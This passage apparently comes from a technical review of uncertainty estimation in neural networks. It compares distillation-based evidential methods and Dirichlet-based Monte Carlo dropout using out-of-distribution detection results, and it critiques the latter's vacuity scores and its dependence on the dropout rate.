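The estimated uncertainty can follow the right trend and still be the wrong size, because the subsets overlap heavily and the classifiers disagree less than they would if each had a fresh dataset. For a simple average, the spread between random 80% subsets is half the spread between fresh datasets of the full size. Different random starting points add some variation, so the error for a neural network could be larger or smaller. Shen and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of the method to future work.

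They also compared how well the methods recognise unfamiliar images, using mutual information as the score. The table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Dropout distillation" copies the variation between 100 passes through one network, with different random parts switched off each time.

| Method | Clothing | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential | 90.3% | 98.7% | 92.9% |
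| Belief Matching | 93.6% | 98.8% | 94.3% |
| Dropout distillation | 87.9% | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Ensemble distillation | 92.7% | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 94.4% | 98.2% | 94.9% |

Bootstrap distillation has the best average, but leads Belief Matching by only about half a point. The benefit is clearer on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation averaged 75.7% and Belief Matching 70.6%. Dropout distillation did worse than the standard evidential network on both datasets, so the source of the variation matters. Shen and colleagues also report that ensemble and bootstrap distillation do better in selective classification.

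The drawback is having to train 100 other networks first. Using fewer reduces the benefit, since detection improved as the number rose from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100.

### Dirichlet-based dropout

Training one network and keeping dropout on during prediction adds variation with less computation. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, convert this variation into a vacuity score. They pass each input through the network 100 times and calculate the mean m and variance of the predicted class's probability. They then calculate the total concentration with the formula that Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki applied to 50 separate networks, S = m(1 − m)/variance − 1, and the uncertainty is K/S. If the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, S is 15, and with two classes the uncertainty is 0.13.

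The method doesn't need an evidential loss, so it has no λ. Hoblos and her co-authors compared it with two evidential networks on the task of predicting which Titanic passengers survived. They used measurements of forest fires as unfamiliar inputs. The table shows accuracy on the test data and median uncertainty for three groups of inputs.

| Method | Accuracy | Test data | Noisy data | Forest fires |
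|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, ReLU | 80.4% | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Evidential, softplus | 76.9% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Dirichlet-based dropout | 77.6% | 0.026 | 0.028 | 2.0 |

Both evidential networks assigned almost no uncertainty to the forest fire data. This is consistent with the fact that evidence can grow without limit when input values are far outside the training range. Dirichlet-based dropout assigned much higher uncertainty to the forest fire data than to the passenger data. When noise was added to the passenger data, however, its accuracy fell to 62.9% while its uncertainty rose only from 0.026 to 0.028.

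On handwritten digits, the method had an accuracy of 99.25% and a median uncertainty of 0.33. Strong noise cut accuracy to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, and raised the uncertainty to 0.53. For pictures of clothing, the uncertainty was 19.19.

A vacuity of 19.19 is impossible in the standard method, where S is at least K and vacuity is at most 1. Here, with ten classes, it means S is about 0.5, which would correspond to negative evidence. The score can still rank inputs, but it isn't the share of belief left uncommitted. The formula for S can also produce negative values, and Hoblos and colleagues remove the minus sign, which could make some scores misleading.

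The method trains only one network, but it runs 100 passes per input, so it loses the speed that made evidential learning attractive. Hoblos and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so they did not test whether the uncertainty falls with more data. The disagreement between passes also depends on the dropout rate, which they set to 0.25 for the passengers and 0.4 for the digits. Removing λ may therefore just make the amount of uncertainty depend on another arbitrary setting.
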